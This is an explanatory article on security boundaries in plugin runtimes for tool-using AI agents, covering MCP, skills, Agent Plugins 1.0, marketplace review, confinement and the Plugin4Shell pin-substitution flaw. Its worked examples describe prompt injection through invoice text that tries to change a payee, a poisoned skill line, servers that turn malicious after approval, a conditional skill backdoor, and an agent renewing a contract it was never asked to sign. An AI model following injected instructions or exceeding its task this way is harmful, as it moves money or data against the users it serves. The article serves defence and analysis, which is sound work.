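# Trust boundaries in plugin runtimes for tool-using AI agents

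## How an installable plugin differs from a tool

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The model only produces text. The *host*, the application around the model, turns that text into file edits, web requests or payments, and controls what the agent can access. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and the code editor VS Code are hosts.

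Developers can extend an agent with a *tool*, which is a single function with a name, a description and typed arguments, or with a *plugin*, which is an installable package that may include instructions, tool servers, background code and screens. This difference affects where security checks can go. A trust boundary is a point where something passes between two parts of a system that do not deserve the same trust, so it needs to be checked. With a tool, most of the checking can happen at one such point, the call. A plugin has several trust boundaries, and some of what it does involves no call.

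### A single tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside programs, and an *MCP server* is a program that offers tools through it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as its worked example. The server first publishes a definition containing the tool's name, `get_weather`, a description of what it does (return current weather for a location), and its one required argument, a string called `location`. The model reads the definition and picks the tool. The host then sends the server a message with the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". The server returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy, along with a field that records whether the call failed.

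That is the whole exchange. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol retired protocol-level sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and the identity of the application that sent it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A call like this is easy to check because the host can show the arguments to a person before the message goes out. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny the call.

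Even with this checkpoint, the host can inspect only what enters and leaves the server, not what the server does in between. A weather server might look up the weather and also keep a copy of every request. The server's developer also writes the tool's description, so hosts must treat the tool's annotations (extra notes about how it behaves) as untrusted unless they already trust the server. A tool's small size doesn't make it safe, but a tool is easier to supervise than an installable plugin because its traffic passes through a point where the host can inspect it.

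### What a plugin adds

A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task matches. Agent Skills' *Specification* has the host load skills in stages. At startup, the host loads every skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task matches, it loads the full instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and opens other files only as needed. All of this text enters the model's context alongside the user's request and changes how the model uses the tools it already has. The format also has an experimental text field, `allowed-tools`, where a skill's author can request permission for specific tools to run without asking the user for approval.

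A plugin can also contain code. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists what a Claude Code plugin can include, such as hooks, which are handlers that run at set moments like just before a tool call, and monitors, which are shell commands that the host starts automatically when a session begins. A plugin can add executables to the shell's search path and bring default settings that replace the main session's system prompt. Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox cover the model's tool calls, including calls to the plugin's own tools. But hooks, monitors and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, and the checkpoint that worked for `get_weather` does not cover them.

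Kapner (2026) writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that installing a plugin gives third-party code access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where many developers keep passwords and access keys. Kapner thinks most developers run the install command without reading any of the source.

A plugin can also direct the agent to a remote server. Even a careful reading of the package then reveals little, because the operator can change how the server behaves without changing any files on the user's machine.

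Plugins also keep settings and data between sessions, and on some hosts they draw their own screens. They also update, sometimes without anyone asking. According to Anthropic, Claude Code updates plugins in the background if automatic updates are on for the catalogue they came from. This is the default for most of Anthropic's official catalogues but not for third-party ones. Unlike a tool call, which ends in seconds, a plugin can stay installed for months and change during that time.

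Many extensions don't need to be packaged as plugins. In their launch post, *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Google engineers Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) advise developers not to build a plugin if they have only a single skill, or one MCP server for one host.

### The Agent Plugins 1.0 package

For some time each vendor had its own plugin format, and developers kept several copies of the same package. Agent Plugins 1.0 is an open specification that defines a common package format. Vercel, a web-hosting company, made the first proposal, and its *Introducing Agent Plugins* credits Amazon Web Services, Anysphere (the maker of the code editor Cursor), GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI with refining it.

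Sahu (2026), in *Packaged, But Not Portable*, found no tagged release in the project's repository and instead dated version 1.0.0 of the standard by the signed commit that published it on 24 July 2026. The public announcement came on 6 August, the date given in GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, and Google joined as a core maintainer the same day.

A plugin in this format is a plain directory:

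```
my-plugin/
├── plugin.json             who the plugin is
├── skills/
│   └── summarize/
│       ├── SKILL.md        instructions for the model
│       └── scripts/        programs that go with them
├── mcp.json                tool servers to start or contact
└── com.example.client/     extras for one host only
```

The file `plugin.json` is the *manifest*. Agent Plugins, which calls the host a "client", requires only two fields in it: the version of the specification and the plugin's name. Eight more are optional, including a version number, an author and a licence. None of the ten lists the plugin's components, and none has a standard meaning as a request for permission. A host has to open the plugin's folders to find out what it contains. Sahu found that 32% of 68,072 plugin bundles from public GitHub repositories listed skills or servers in the manifest anyway, in fields that a conforming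 host must ignore.

Each immediate subfolder of `skills/` that contains a `SKILL.md` file counts as one skill. The other standard component is `mcp.json`. A `stdio` entry in this file holds a command, which the host uses to start a program on the user's machine. A `streamable-http` entry holds a web address, which the host connects to. The entries look much alike, but the local program can typically read whatever the user can read, while the remote server receives only what the agent sends it. Nobody on the user's side can tell where that data goes afterward.

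The last directory is named after a web domain written backwards, so that no two hosts use the same name. GitHub's, `com.github.copilot/`, holds custom agents, commands, rules and hooks, and other hosts ignore it. This keeps the common format small, but it puts hooks, background workers and panels in the part of the package that the standard sets no rules for.

Under the specification, a host must refuse any file path in the package that leads outside the plugin's own directory, for instance through a symbolic link. This restricts only which package files the host will open. The rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", as the specification puts it, so a running program from the package can open the user's other files unless the host separately prevents it. By design, the format leaves permissions and sandboxing to each host.

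Only 19.7% of the bundles in Sahu's corpus had a manifest at the top of the package, where the standard puts it. The rest kept it in a vendor-specific directory.

### Four decisions inside "install"

Soldani splits installing a plugin into four decisions, though people talk about it as one act, and points out that making one of these decisions does not mean having made the others.

1. **Trusting a catalogue.** A catalogue, or marketplace, is a list of available plugins, usually kept in a Git repository. Adding one means accepting its source and the route by which its updates arrive.
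2. **Acquiring the files.** A particular set of files, at a particular version, arrives on the disk.
3. **Enabling them in a scope.** The plugin becomes active for one user, for one project or for everybody who works on a repository.
4. **Authorising what they do.** The plugin's components start processes, add prompts, use credentials and contact other systems.

In ordinary use, these decisions happen separately. In VS Code, adding a marketplace lets users browse its plugins but doesn't install or enable any of them. The editor shows a trust prompt the first time a user installs from a new marketplace, but its documentation states that trusting the marketplace is no substitute for reviewing each plugin. In Claude Code, a developer can enable a plugin for every collaborator on a repository by committing one line to a shared settings file, but each collaborator must still run the install command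 to get the plugin's files. Somebody else has therefore enabled the plugin for them before they install it.

A single Claude Code shell command can also combine these decisions. It can add a new catalogue without asking for confirmation, fetch a plugin from it and enable that plugin unless its author set it to start disabled. The fourth decision is then made by default. Soldani notes that no install step reviews what the components will do, and in Claude Code they run with the user's rights as soon as they are enabled.

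Organisations that manage many machines tend to want to make these decisions separately, and GitHub's enterprise settings show roughly how. One setting restricts which marketplaces people may install from, and another installs or blocks particular plugins. A separate allowlist approves or blocks individual MCP servers by address, command or name, even those inside a plugin the organisation has already accepted. The specification's maintainers make a similar distinction. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) separates finding a package from trusting or executing it, and assigns trust and execution to publishers, to systems that trace a package's origin, and to the host's own policy.

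### Paperclip, a runtime with the missing parts

Agent Plugins leaves much to the host, and the developers of one host, Paperclip, have documented how they fill the gap. Paperclip is an application for running teams of AI agents. People assign tasks, the agents carry them out, and the application tracks the work. *Plugins*, Paperclip's guide for operators, describes a plugin as software that extends Paperclip itself, with its own code, process and place on the screen. Each plugin comes as a package for npm, the JavaScript package system, with a manifest in a format Paperclip designed.

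The plugin's code runs in a *worker*, a background process that can react to events, run scheduled jobs and receive messages from outside services. When the worker sends a request to Paperclip, Paperclip checks whether the plugin has the required *capability*, a named permission for one kind of operation, and returns an error if it doesn't. Examples from the guide are reading one company's issues and sending messages to outside services. A *launcher* is a button, menu entry or panel through which the plugin opens its own interface. For credentials, the plugin's configuration holds a *secret reference*, an identifier for a stored password or key, which the worker asks Paperclip to resolve.

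This system also has tools, but registering them for agents is only one of many things a plugin can do. Paperclip's *Plugin SDK*, the reference for plugin authors, lists nearly thirty interfaces that a worker can use, including ones for outgoing web requests, a database, logs, projects and the agents themselves.

The plugin runtime is in alpha, and Paperclip's developers warn of breaking changes. It illustrates how one team divided up the problem, but it is weak evidence of what the industry will settle on.

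### An invoice plugin

Consider a hypothetical plugin that a small company installs to deal with supplier invoices. It has these parts:

- a skill, `check-invoice`, which tells the agent how to compare an invoice with the purchase order and when to raise a query;
- a worker, which fetches new invoices every hour and offers the agent a tool, `pay_invoice`;
- a panel, which opens from a launcher in the sidebar and lists what the company owes;
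- one network destination, the accounting service at `api.ledger.example`;
- one secret reference, `ledger-key`, which stands for the company's access key to that service;
- one high-risk action, paying an invoice.

Invoice 1187, from a paper supplier, is due, and the amount is 4,200 euros.

If the company had given its agent only the tool, the agent would propose a call to `pay_invoice` with an invoice number, an amount and a payee, and the bookkeeper would read those three values and approve or refuse. The plugin includes the same call, but by the time the bookkeeper sees it, the worker has fetched the invoice with nobody watching, the skill has influenced whether the agent thinks the invoice is in order, and the panel has displayed the figure the bookkeeper will check the amount against. If any of those parts is wrong or hostile, the bookkeeper can read the call carefully and still approve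 the wrong payment.

### Seven boundaries, and why one flag cannot cover them

The places where the host has to check something come to seven.

| Boundary | The two sides | What the host must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Package integrity | The files that someone reviewed; the files that run | Are they the same files? |
| Worker permissions | The plugin's background code; the host's data and the user's machine | Which operations may this code perform, and what stops the others? |
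| Network | The plugin's code; servers elsewhere | Which addresses may it contact, and what can leave by that route? |
| Secrets | The stored credential; the code that needs to use it | Can the plugin use the credential without holding a copy? |
| Interface | The plugin's panel; the host's own pages and the user's login | Can the panel read, alter or imitate what surrounds it? |
| High-risk approval | The action that a person approved; the action that takes place | Are the payee, the amount and the invoice the same? |
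| Compatibility | The version and host for which someone granted permissions; the version and host in use now | Do the old grants still apply? |

A single setting that marks a plugin as trusted would oversimplify all this. Most install prompts feel like that setting, whether or not their designers intended it.

A yes-or-no setting cannot hold the details needed for integrity, network access and approval. Checking integrity requires a fingerprint of the files. Network access requires a list of addresses, which for the invoice plugin has one entry. The approval covers one payment of 4,200 euros to one supplier, and it should expire once the payment is made.

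The answers also vary independently. According to security guidance for VS Code, trusting a publisher does not establish that every tool result is safe. For example, the invoice plugin's publisher may be honest and its files intact, but a dishonest supplier can still send an invoice containing text that asks the model to change the payee. The guidance also separates approval from confinement, so approving a command does not widen its sandbox. A host that stored both in one flag could not record that a command is approved but still confined.

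Paperclip restricts different parts of the same plugin differently. According to its instructions for plugin authors, the worker is trusted code, but its requests to the host are subject to capabilities. The plugin's interface runs as part of Paperclip's own web page, and the capabilities in the manifest do not sandbox it. An operator who sees "read issues in this company" on the permissions card therefore learns what the worker may request, but the card does not limit what the interface can do.

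People will click through the seven questions if they face them for every plugin, and a company that wrote a plugin for its own three employees may reasonably want a single switch. A host can offer that switch as long as it records the seven answers separately. Then, if the invoice plugin's next version needs to contact a second address, the host can block that address and prompt the user about it, without reopening the other six questions or automatically allowing the address because somebody once clicked "trust".

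## Three views of where trust in a plugin should rest

People who build and secure agent hosts disagree about which of these checks should matter most. Some want a competent reviewer to judge the package before anyone installs it. Others want the host to confine the plugin while it runs, regardless of the review. The maintainers of Agent Plugins standardised only the package and left review and confinement to each host.

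Organisations often hold more than one of these views. OpenAI runs a plugin directory with a review step, publishes security guidance that relies on enforced limits, and helped write Agent Plugins. The disagreement is mostly about which safeguard has to hold when the others fail.

### Judge the package before anyone installs it

The argument for reviewing plugins before release is that users can't judge the code themselves. A bookkeeper who installs an invoice plugin can't tell from its code whether its worker copies the company's access key to a stranger's server. A reviewer who can tell needs to check the code only once for every later customer to benefit. If the reviewer rejects the package, the hostile code never reaches a customer's machine, so the customer's safety doesn't depend on the sandbox containing it.

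According to Cursor's *Marketplace security*, its staff manually review every plugin before listing it and every update before releasing it, so changes in the author's repository don't reach users automatically. Cursor works with a small group of partners it trusts, requires all plugins to be open source, and immediately removes any plugin it decides puts users at risk. The review is manageable because the plugins are mostly text files and scripts and contain no binaries. Even so, Cursor tells users that they install plugins at their own risk and recommends that they read the source first, so users still have to make some of the judgements that the review was supposed to make for them.

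Anthropic commits to reviewing the software in its directories, initially and on an ongoing basis, for safety, security and compatibility. Most developer community submissions to its plugin directory get a lighter check than Cursor gives. Every submission gets a basic automated review, and only plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge get additional review. Anthropic warns users that there are limits to what it can review. An author can start the submission process while the code is still private by agreeing to upload the source for automated scanning and let Anthropic reviewers see it, but must make the repository public before the plugin can appear in the directory.

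OpenAI has a similar sequence. According to its *Submit plugins*, an author uploads the package as a ZIP file, resolves any issues the automated checks find, and waits for approval before publishing. Its *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the directory and start from the premise that "the plugin ecosystem is built on trust".

Marketplace operators developed much of this routine for ordinary editor extensions. Microsoft (2025) described several layers of checking for VS Code's marketplace. A static scan, which examines the files without running them, blocks known malware. Microsoft scans each new package again shortly after publication, because scanner databases can lag behind new malware, and periodically rescans the whole marketplace. It also runs each incoming package in a sandbox to check for malicious behaviour. Security engineers review anything the later scans or the sandbox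 flag before removing it, to avoid removing harmless extensions.

The alternative is to investigate and remove plugins after someone reports them. The Open VSX Registry, which distributes extensions for VS Code-compatible editors, relied mainly on this approach. Removing an extension protects future users, but not those whose credentials it has already sent away. The registry is now introducing stronger protections, which Christopher Guindon describes in the Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*.

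Review can also catch malicious instructions that permission checks miss. Suppose the `check-invoice` skill contained a line telling the agent to treat every invoice from one supplier as already matched to its purchase order. The agent would use only permitted tools, for purposes that look normal, so no permission check would fail, but someone reading the skill could notice the line. Kapner describes malicious text in an otherwise legitimate skill as the one route of attack with no automated defence, which makes a human reader more valuable here than anywhere else in the package.

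All of this helps only people who install through the reviewed catalogue. Nesbitt's *Skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that most skill loaders accept the address of any Git repository. A user who pastes in such an address skips the registry's checks and must rely on whatever information GitHub has about the account that owns the repository. Installing one skill can also run install commands for several package managers, based on a manifest the user never read. A reviewer who reads only the skill's folder hasn't examined the software those commands fetch.

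### Confine the plugin while it runs

Supporters of confinement doubt that reading a package can establish what it will do. Skills are their best evidence. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) stress that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, though many people take it for a fixed workflow. The model chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can produce different calls with a different model, task or context. A reviewer who approves the text of `check-invoice` therefore cannot list the calls that will follow from it.

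Pirch and colleagues propose treating the agent the way an operating system treats its users and programs. To read a file on an ordinary computer, a program must make a *system call*, a request to the *kernel* (the core of the operating system), which checks whether the program may have the file. In their analogy, the agent's runtime (here, the host) is the kernel, tools are system calls, and skills are programs. The model's context is like memory, and scheduled jobs are like the system's scheduler.

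The model corresponds to an untrusted user of an operating system. It can fall for instructions hidden in an invoice, much as an employee can fall for a phishing email. A sound operating system limits the damage without depending on the employee's good sense. Pirch and colleagues consider it infeasible, for the foreseeable future, to make models resist such attacks reliably, so they want protections that still work when an attacker controls everything the model writes.

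For the invoice plugin, the host would check every sensitive operation against a short list of permissions. If text in invoice 1187 led the model to try to send the company's accounts to another server, the host would block the request because `api.ledger.example` is the only permitted address. It could do this without interpreting the text or determining whether the supplier was dishonest. Pirch and colleagues suggest that skills declare their permissions in advance, as phone apps do, and that the runtime enforce them at every tool call. A weather skill would have no access to private email, and a skill for summarising documents would have no network access unless somebody granted it.

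The analogy with operating systems is weakest for memory. An operating system keeps programs from reading one another's memory, but all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. When the model calls `pay_invoice` from that context, the host can't easily determine whether the bookkeeper's request, the skill or the invoice prompted the call. A permission granted to a skill is therefore harder to enforce than one granted to a program. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill in a fresh context and labelling text with its origin. They consider such isolation feasible but found no attempt at it in the four agents.

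They also left coding agents such as Claude Code out of the study because vendors control those environments more tightly. Applying their argument to the hosts that load Agent Plugins is reasonable, but it goes beyond their evidence. They also accept that people tire of permission prompts and grant too much access, as phone users have long done.

The other main argument for confinement is that a remote server can change while the package stays the same. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Nik Kale, an engineer who works on enterprise AI platforms, distinguishes artifact integrity from behavioural integrity. Artifact integrity means that the files are authentic. Behavioural integrity means that a tool behaves as described and does nothing else. In Kale's example, a tool passes every check when its developer publishes it, but weeks later its server starts copying the data in users' requests. The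 signature still matches because the package's files have not changed.

Researchers have demonstrated changes of this kind. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a server offering a "random fact of the day" that seems harmless at first but later steals data or manipulates other tools. It also cites Invariant Labs, whose researchers extracted SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) and configuration files from Claude Desktop and Cursor. These proofs of concept show that the attack works, but not how often criminals use it.

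Directory rules can allow the same thing. After a plugin's first publication, OpenAI picks up changes to its MCP server automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. Developers must upload a new ZIP only to change the plugin's metadata or skills. This is practical, since few developers would accept a wait for approval every time they fixed a server bug. But a plugin's original approval may be weak evidence of how its server behaves a few months later.

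Kale's remedy is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the MCP server and makes three checks on every call:

1. The tool that the agent is calling must be the one whose specification it accepted earlier.
2. The server may contact only the addresses that its developer declared.
3. The reply must have the declared format, without unexpected fields.

The tool ships with the developer's signed declarations, so nobody can change them without detection. Kale reports that a lightweight version of this scheme adds less than 10 milliseconds per call.

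The second check works only where the proxy can monitor the server's connections, which usually means on a machine the company controls. With `api.ledger.example`, the company's proxy can monitor only the request and the reply. If the accounting service's operator began passing invoices to a third party, both messages could look the same as before. Kale rates the remaining risk from changed behaviour as low to medium when a proxy monitors addresses and outputs. That seems optimistic for servers that other people run, where the host's best protection is to send less data.

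Permissions can also be too coarse to express what a company wants. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task at hand and requiring separate approval for new commitments. A host that enforced only "may make payments up to 5,000 euros" would allow the renewal.

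OpenAI wants these controls to work even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, and warns that the software connecting a model to its tools doesn't isolate anything by itself. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* likewise tells plugin authors to request only the access they need and to assume that malicious instructions will reach their servers. This advice implies that OpenAI doesn't expect its own directory review to be enough.

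Kale doesn't think confinement is enough either. A proxy needs a trustworthy declaration to detect that a tool has departed from its declared behaviour, and the publisher has to supply that declaration before the tool runs.

### Standardise the package and leave trust to each host

The Agent Plugins maintainers left both review and confinement out of version 1.0. According to the Agent Plugins guidance for host developers, the format does not prescribe installation sources, update behaviour, permission prompts, trust policy or sandboxing. The maintainers and their supporters give different reasons for different omissions.

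| Left to each host | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Installation, enterprise policy and approval screens | Code editors, command-line tools and managed company platforms have different obligations to their users (Hou and colleagues) |
| Registries, marketplaces and search | Finding packages across an ecosystem is a separate problem from packaging them (Kirschner) |
| Publisher identity, origin and signatures | These belong to publishers, to systems that trace origin, and to the host's policy (Kirschner) |
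| Hooks, commands, custom agents and interface extensions | Hosts don't yet agree on what these mean or on how to secure them (Kirschner) |
| Whether to support local servers, remote servers or both | Requiring both would enlarge what each host has to build and trust (Agent Plugins) |
| Sign-in and storage of credentials | No separate reason, though the specification bars secrets from package settings because anyone with the package can read them (Agent Plugins) |

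These reasons contain two different arguments. Hou and colleagues, writing for Google on 6 August 2026, describe the omission of permissions, sandboxing and checks on origin as "the right call" because hosts have different duties. A developer trying out a plugin on a spare laptop and a bank deploying it to 10,000 employees shouldn't have to follow the same installation policy. If that is correct, a later version of the format should leave them out too.

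Kirschner's argument, published the same day, depends more on timing. Kirschner says hooks and interface extensions may join the standard once several hosts have built them in compatible ways. A proposal must begin with a concrete need that several hosts share and evidence that their developers will give the new feature the same meaning. Kirschner wrote on behalf of the Agent Plugins steering committee, in a guest post on the blog of the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP. The foundation does not run Agent Plugins, and the post does not represent its position on plugin security.

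Permissions illustrate the worry about acting too early. Suppose the standard manifest had a field for network addresses, and the invoice plugin listed `api.ledger.example`. A host with a network sandbox could block every other address, while a host without one could only display the line. The bookkeeper would read the same assurance in both applications, though only the first could enforce the restriction. Existing hosts already differ this much, since Paperclip's capabilities don't cover a plugin's interface and Claude Code's permission rules don't cover its hooks.

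Agent Plugins' versioning rules let authors keep targeting old versions and forbid the maintainers from ever reusing a published schema identifier for different contents. That stability helps authors, but if version 1.0 had defined permissions badly, hosts might have had to support the bad definition for years.

The maintainers knew what they were leaving out. Open Plugin, an earlier draft from Vercel's developers, deferred a long list of security work to future versions, including permission declarations for files, networks and tools, restrictions enforced by the host, signatures linking a package to its source, and a way to supply secrets without letting one plugin read another's. The draft also sketched a record of installations and updates, with the time, the person or program responsible, the plugin's version and the outcome. According to API Evangelist's *Agent Plugins*, the repository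 for 1.0 still lists a trust model, signatures, secrets and a registry as open questions.

Critics reply that harmful packages will appear before those questions are settled. Blake Crosley argues in *Agent Plugins 1.0*, an August 2026 post on a personal blog, that a portable package format without a way to establish origin "is also a portable attack format". An attacker can now get the same poisoned plugin into several hosts without adapting it. GitHub alone supports the format in VS Code and three Copilot products, on every Copilot plan. Crosley points to ElasticBack, an August 2026 study by Sui and colleagues, who used a single skill document to plant a backdoor that took effect only under certain conditions. A reviewer who tried the skill without meeting those conditions might see nothing wrong.

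The objection is sound, but it supports a smaller change than it first appears to. Attackers could already publish to several hosts by repackaging, as honest developers did, so the format makes an existing attack easier. Signatures also would not have exposed Sui and colleagues' backdoor, since a publisher can sign a poisoned skill as easily as a clean one.

A shared record of origin would help most in removing harmful plugins. The format lets a plugin move between hosts but provides no common way for hosts to share warnings about it. If Cursor removes a harmful plugin today, another host can try to recognise the same package by comparing details in its manifest, such as the name, author and repository address, but the standard doesn't require anyone to verify these details, and the attacker can change them.

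Leaving installation to hosts also has a more ordinary drawback. Apache Magpie is an Apache Software Foundation project that distributes agent skills. Its developers warn that install commands, catalogue formats and host-specific manifests still change from release to release. They treat marketplace entries as a convenience and keep the foundation's source release as the authoritative version. Anyone whose marketplace installation breaks can install from the signed release or the project's repository instead. A large foundation can maintain these alternatives, but a developer working alone on an invoice plugin probably won't.

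### Facts that could settle the disagreement

Researchers have so far given plugins little attention. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 into 17 categories, and only one paper dealt mainly with the packaging of skills and plugins. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the initial search terms included "sandbox" and "access control" but not "plugin", "skill" or "supply chain", although Rashidi widened the search as new vocabulary turned up.

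That single packaging paper set out seventeen threat scenarios and checked them against five confirmed incidents. It traced the most severe threats to three features of the frameworks: they don't separate data from instructions, one approval lasts indefinitely, and marketplaces don't have to review what they list. Better review would address only the last of these. The evidence for confinement is also incomplete, because Rashidi found no paper that compared isolation and access control on a shared benchmark. This literature doesn't yet show which stops more attacks, or how much a host gains by using both.

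Much of the disagreement therefore depends on facts that a host's developers can test. For example, the value of review depends on whether the code that runs is the code the reviewer approved. If a host can fetch different files afterwards, even a review with no mistakes protects only the people who received the reviewed version.

Confinement works only if the host enforces the plugin's permissions. The operating-system analogy assumes that the host controls access to everything the plugin might try to reach. If the invoice worker can open a file or a network connection without going through the host, its list of permissions doesn't restrict it, and the case for careful review becomes stronger.

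Secrets and screens are harder to confine than files. A plugin that receives `ledger-key` to use it can also copy it, and a panel that can alter the host's own page can show the bookkeeper a false amount. If hosts can't isolate secrets and screens, a company has to trust the plugin's publisher with both, however strict the other limits on the plugin are.

Approvals are supposed to catch what review and permissions let through, so it matters whether a plugin can change an action after someone approves it. If the plugin can change the payee after the bookkeeper approves invoice 1187, the approval delays the payment but provides very little protection.

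Leaving trust to each host also raises the question of whether refusals can be proved. A company that runs the invoice plugin in two applications may have two sets of permissions and two sets of rules for what an update may change. When one application reports that it blocked a payment, the company's auditor needs evidence of which rule applied and that no money moved, and must be able to check that evidence without relying on the application.

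## Does the package that was reviewed match the package that runs?

A reviewer approves one exact set of files, the *artifact*. The files that a host later loads on another machine can differ from the artifact even if both are labeled "invoice plugin 1.4.0". The name and version number are only text that the publisher typed into the manifest.

In September 2026 the security company AIR reported that four widely used coding agents could load the wrong files even when a marketplace had specified the exact version to install. That flaw is simple to fix. An earlier AIR experiment showed that a plugin can become harmful even when its files exactly match the reviewed ones, which is a harder problem.

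### From the author's machine to a running plugin

The author first builds the plugin. For a folder of skills, this may only mean copying text files. But the invoice plugin's worker and panel are programs, and a build tool turns their source code into the compact files that users receive. A reviewer who reads the source on GitHub hasn't read those files. The build may also pull in other people's libraries, and two builds a week apart can pull in different versions.

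The author then submits the plugin to a marketplace, either by uploading the files or by giving the address of a Git repository. With an upload, the marketplace has its own copy, which the author can't alter. If the author gives an address instead, the files stay under the author's control and the marketplace's catalogue only records where to fetch them. Review and listing come next. If the listing is an address, each user's host downloads the plugin from the author's repository, perhaps months after the review.

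Download and installation can happen with nobody watching. In May, GitHub (2026) announced that companies can have plugins install automatically for everyone who uses Copilot CLI, its command-line agent. This saves a lot of setup work, but one wrong package can reach every machine before anyone has opened it.

Updates repeat most of these steps, usually with less attention. GitHub's desktop app for Copilot now shows each plugin's current version and lets people update plugins one at a time, according to release notes that GitHub (2026) published in August. Snowflake's *Cortex Code changelog* records a broader change to that company's coding agent, which now enforces its plugin policy when it discovers, installs, enables and updates a plugin. A host that applied its policy only at installation would let a later version in unchecked. (An update may also ask for new permissions, which the host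 has to judge separately.)

The last stage is revocation, when a marketplace withdraws a plugin it no longer trusts. The hard part is dealing with copies that people have already installed.

### What a digest, a signature and a pin can prove

A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single letter changes about half the bits. A plugin is a folder, so the program computes a digest for each file, lists the file paths and digests in a fixed order, then computes a digest of the list. If anyone edits, adds, renames or removes a file, the final digest changes.

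An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file with the same SHA-256 digest as a reviewed one. A dishonest author would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far from feasible. The author needs fewer because they can prepare files before the review and search for any pair, one harmless and one harmful, with the same digest.

A digest helps only if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't edit. If the invoice plugin's files and their digest sit on the same server, whoever replaces the files can replace the digest too. A *signature* addresses this by having the publisher or reviewer sign the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest.

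*Build provenance* is a signed statement from the service that built the package. It lists the source repository, the source version, the build instructions and the digest of the result, so it connects the source code that a reviewer read to the compiled files that users receive. An independent party can also repeat the build. If the second build gives the same digest, users no longer have to rely on the build service's statement alone. Many builds fail this test for reasons unrelated to tampering, such as writing the current date into a file.

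A *pin* fixes an installation to one exact version. The best pins include a digest or equivalent, because a publisher can attach an old version number to new files.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | These files are identical to the ones from which somebody computed the digest | Who wrote the files, and whether anyone reviewed them |
| Signature | A holder of this private key signed this digest | Whether a thief has the key, and whether a safer version has since come out |
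| Build provenance | The build service states that it made these files from this source | Whether the source is honest, and whether an attacker controlled the service |
| Pin | Somebody chose this exact version | Whether the host received it |
| Review | A reviewer found no reason to reject these files on that date | What the reviewer missed, and whether users get the same files |

A pin is an instruction, so it proves nothing about the installed files until the host compares it with what arrived.

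Even together, these checks don't prove that a plugin will behave well, because they don't cover the remote servers it contacts or the tool calls a model will make. They also can't confirm that a user chose the right plugin, so they will still pass if someone installs a lookalike whose name differs by one letter.

A reviewer's signed statement is most useful when it contains the digest of the reviewed artifact, because the host can then compare that digest with the files it is about to load. If the statement gives only a version number, the host can't make this comparison.

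### Plugin4Shell

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026 by Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, covers Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. On all four, a marketplace could pin a plugin to a *commit*, a saved snapshot of a Git repository, so that later changes to the repository wouldn't reach users. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash computed from its contents.

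All four hosts requested the pinned commit, but none confirmed which commit it had received, although they had the information needed to detect a substitution. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could deliver different code while the host recorded a successful installation at the pinned commit. The researchers didn't need to break the hash to do this.

Constantin (2026), in an article for The Next Web also titled *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the host checks which commit is in the folder and stops if it differs from the pin.

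The host has to make this comparison because, as AIR points out, the host turns the pin into files. A marketplace could review a plugin carefully and record the correct pin, and its users could still receive different files. AIR says marketplaces could block one variant of the attack by restricting where plugins may be stored, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

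An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists the likely routes: an author who turns hostile, a stolen maintainer account, or a repository transferred to a new owner. AIR says the flaw needs no click from the victim and leaves millions of agents vulnerable. That figure measures exposure, not how many people an attacker reached.

On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account of the fixes with the vendors' own pages:

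| Host | Fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | The changelog had no entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | On 4 August Google confirmed that it had deprecated the product and would not patch it |

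Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the later entries for Copilot versions 1.0.117-0 to 1.0.118-2, from 25 to 28 November, and they don't mention a check on the fetched commit either. This is only weak evidence that the check is missing, since Anthropic shipped its own fix without mentioning it. Until GitHub confirms a fix, a company that uses Copilot should assume that a pin alone doesn't guarantee which files it gets, even though GitHub's reference page describes pinned installations as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

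Google moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. Anyone who stays on the old program keeps the flaw.

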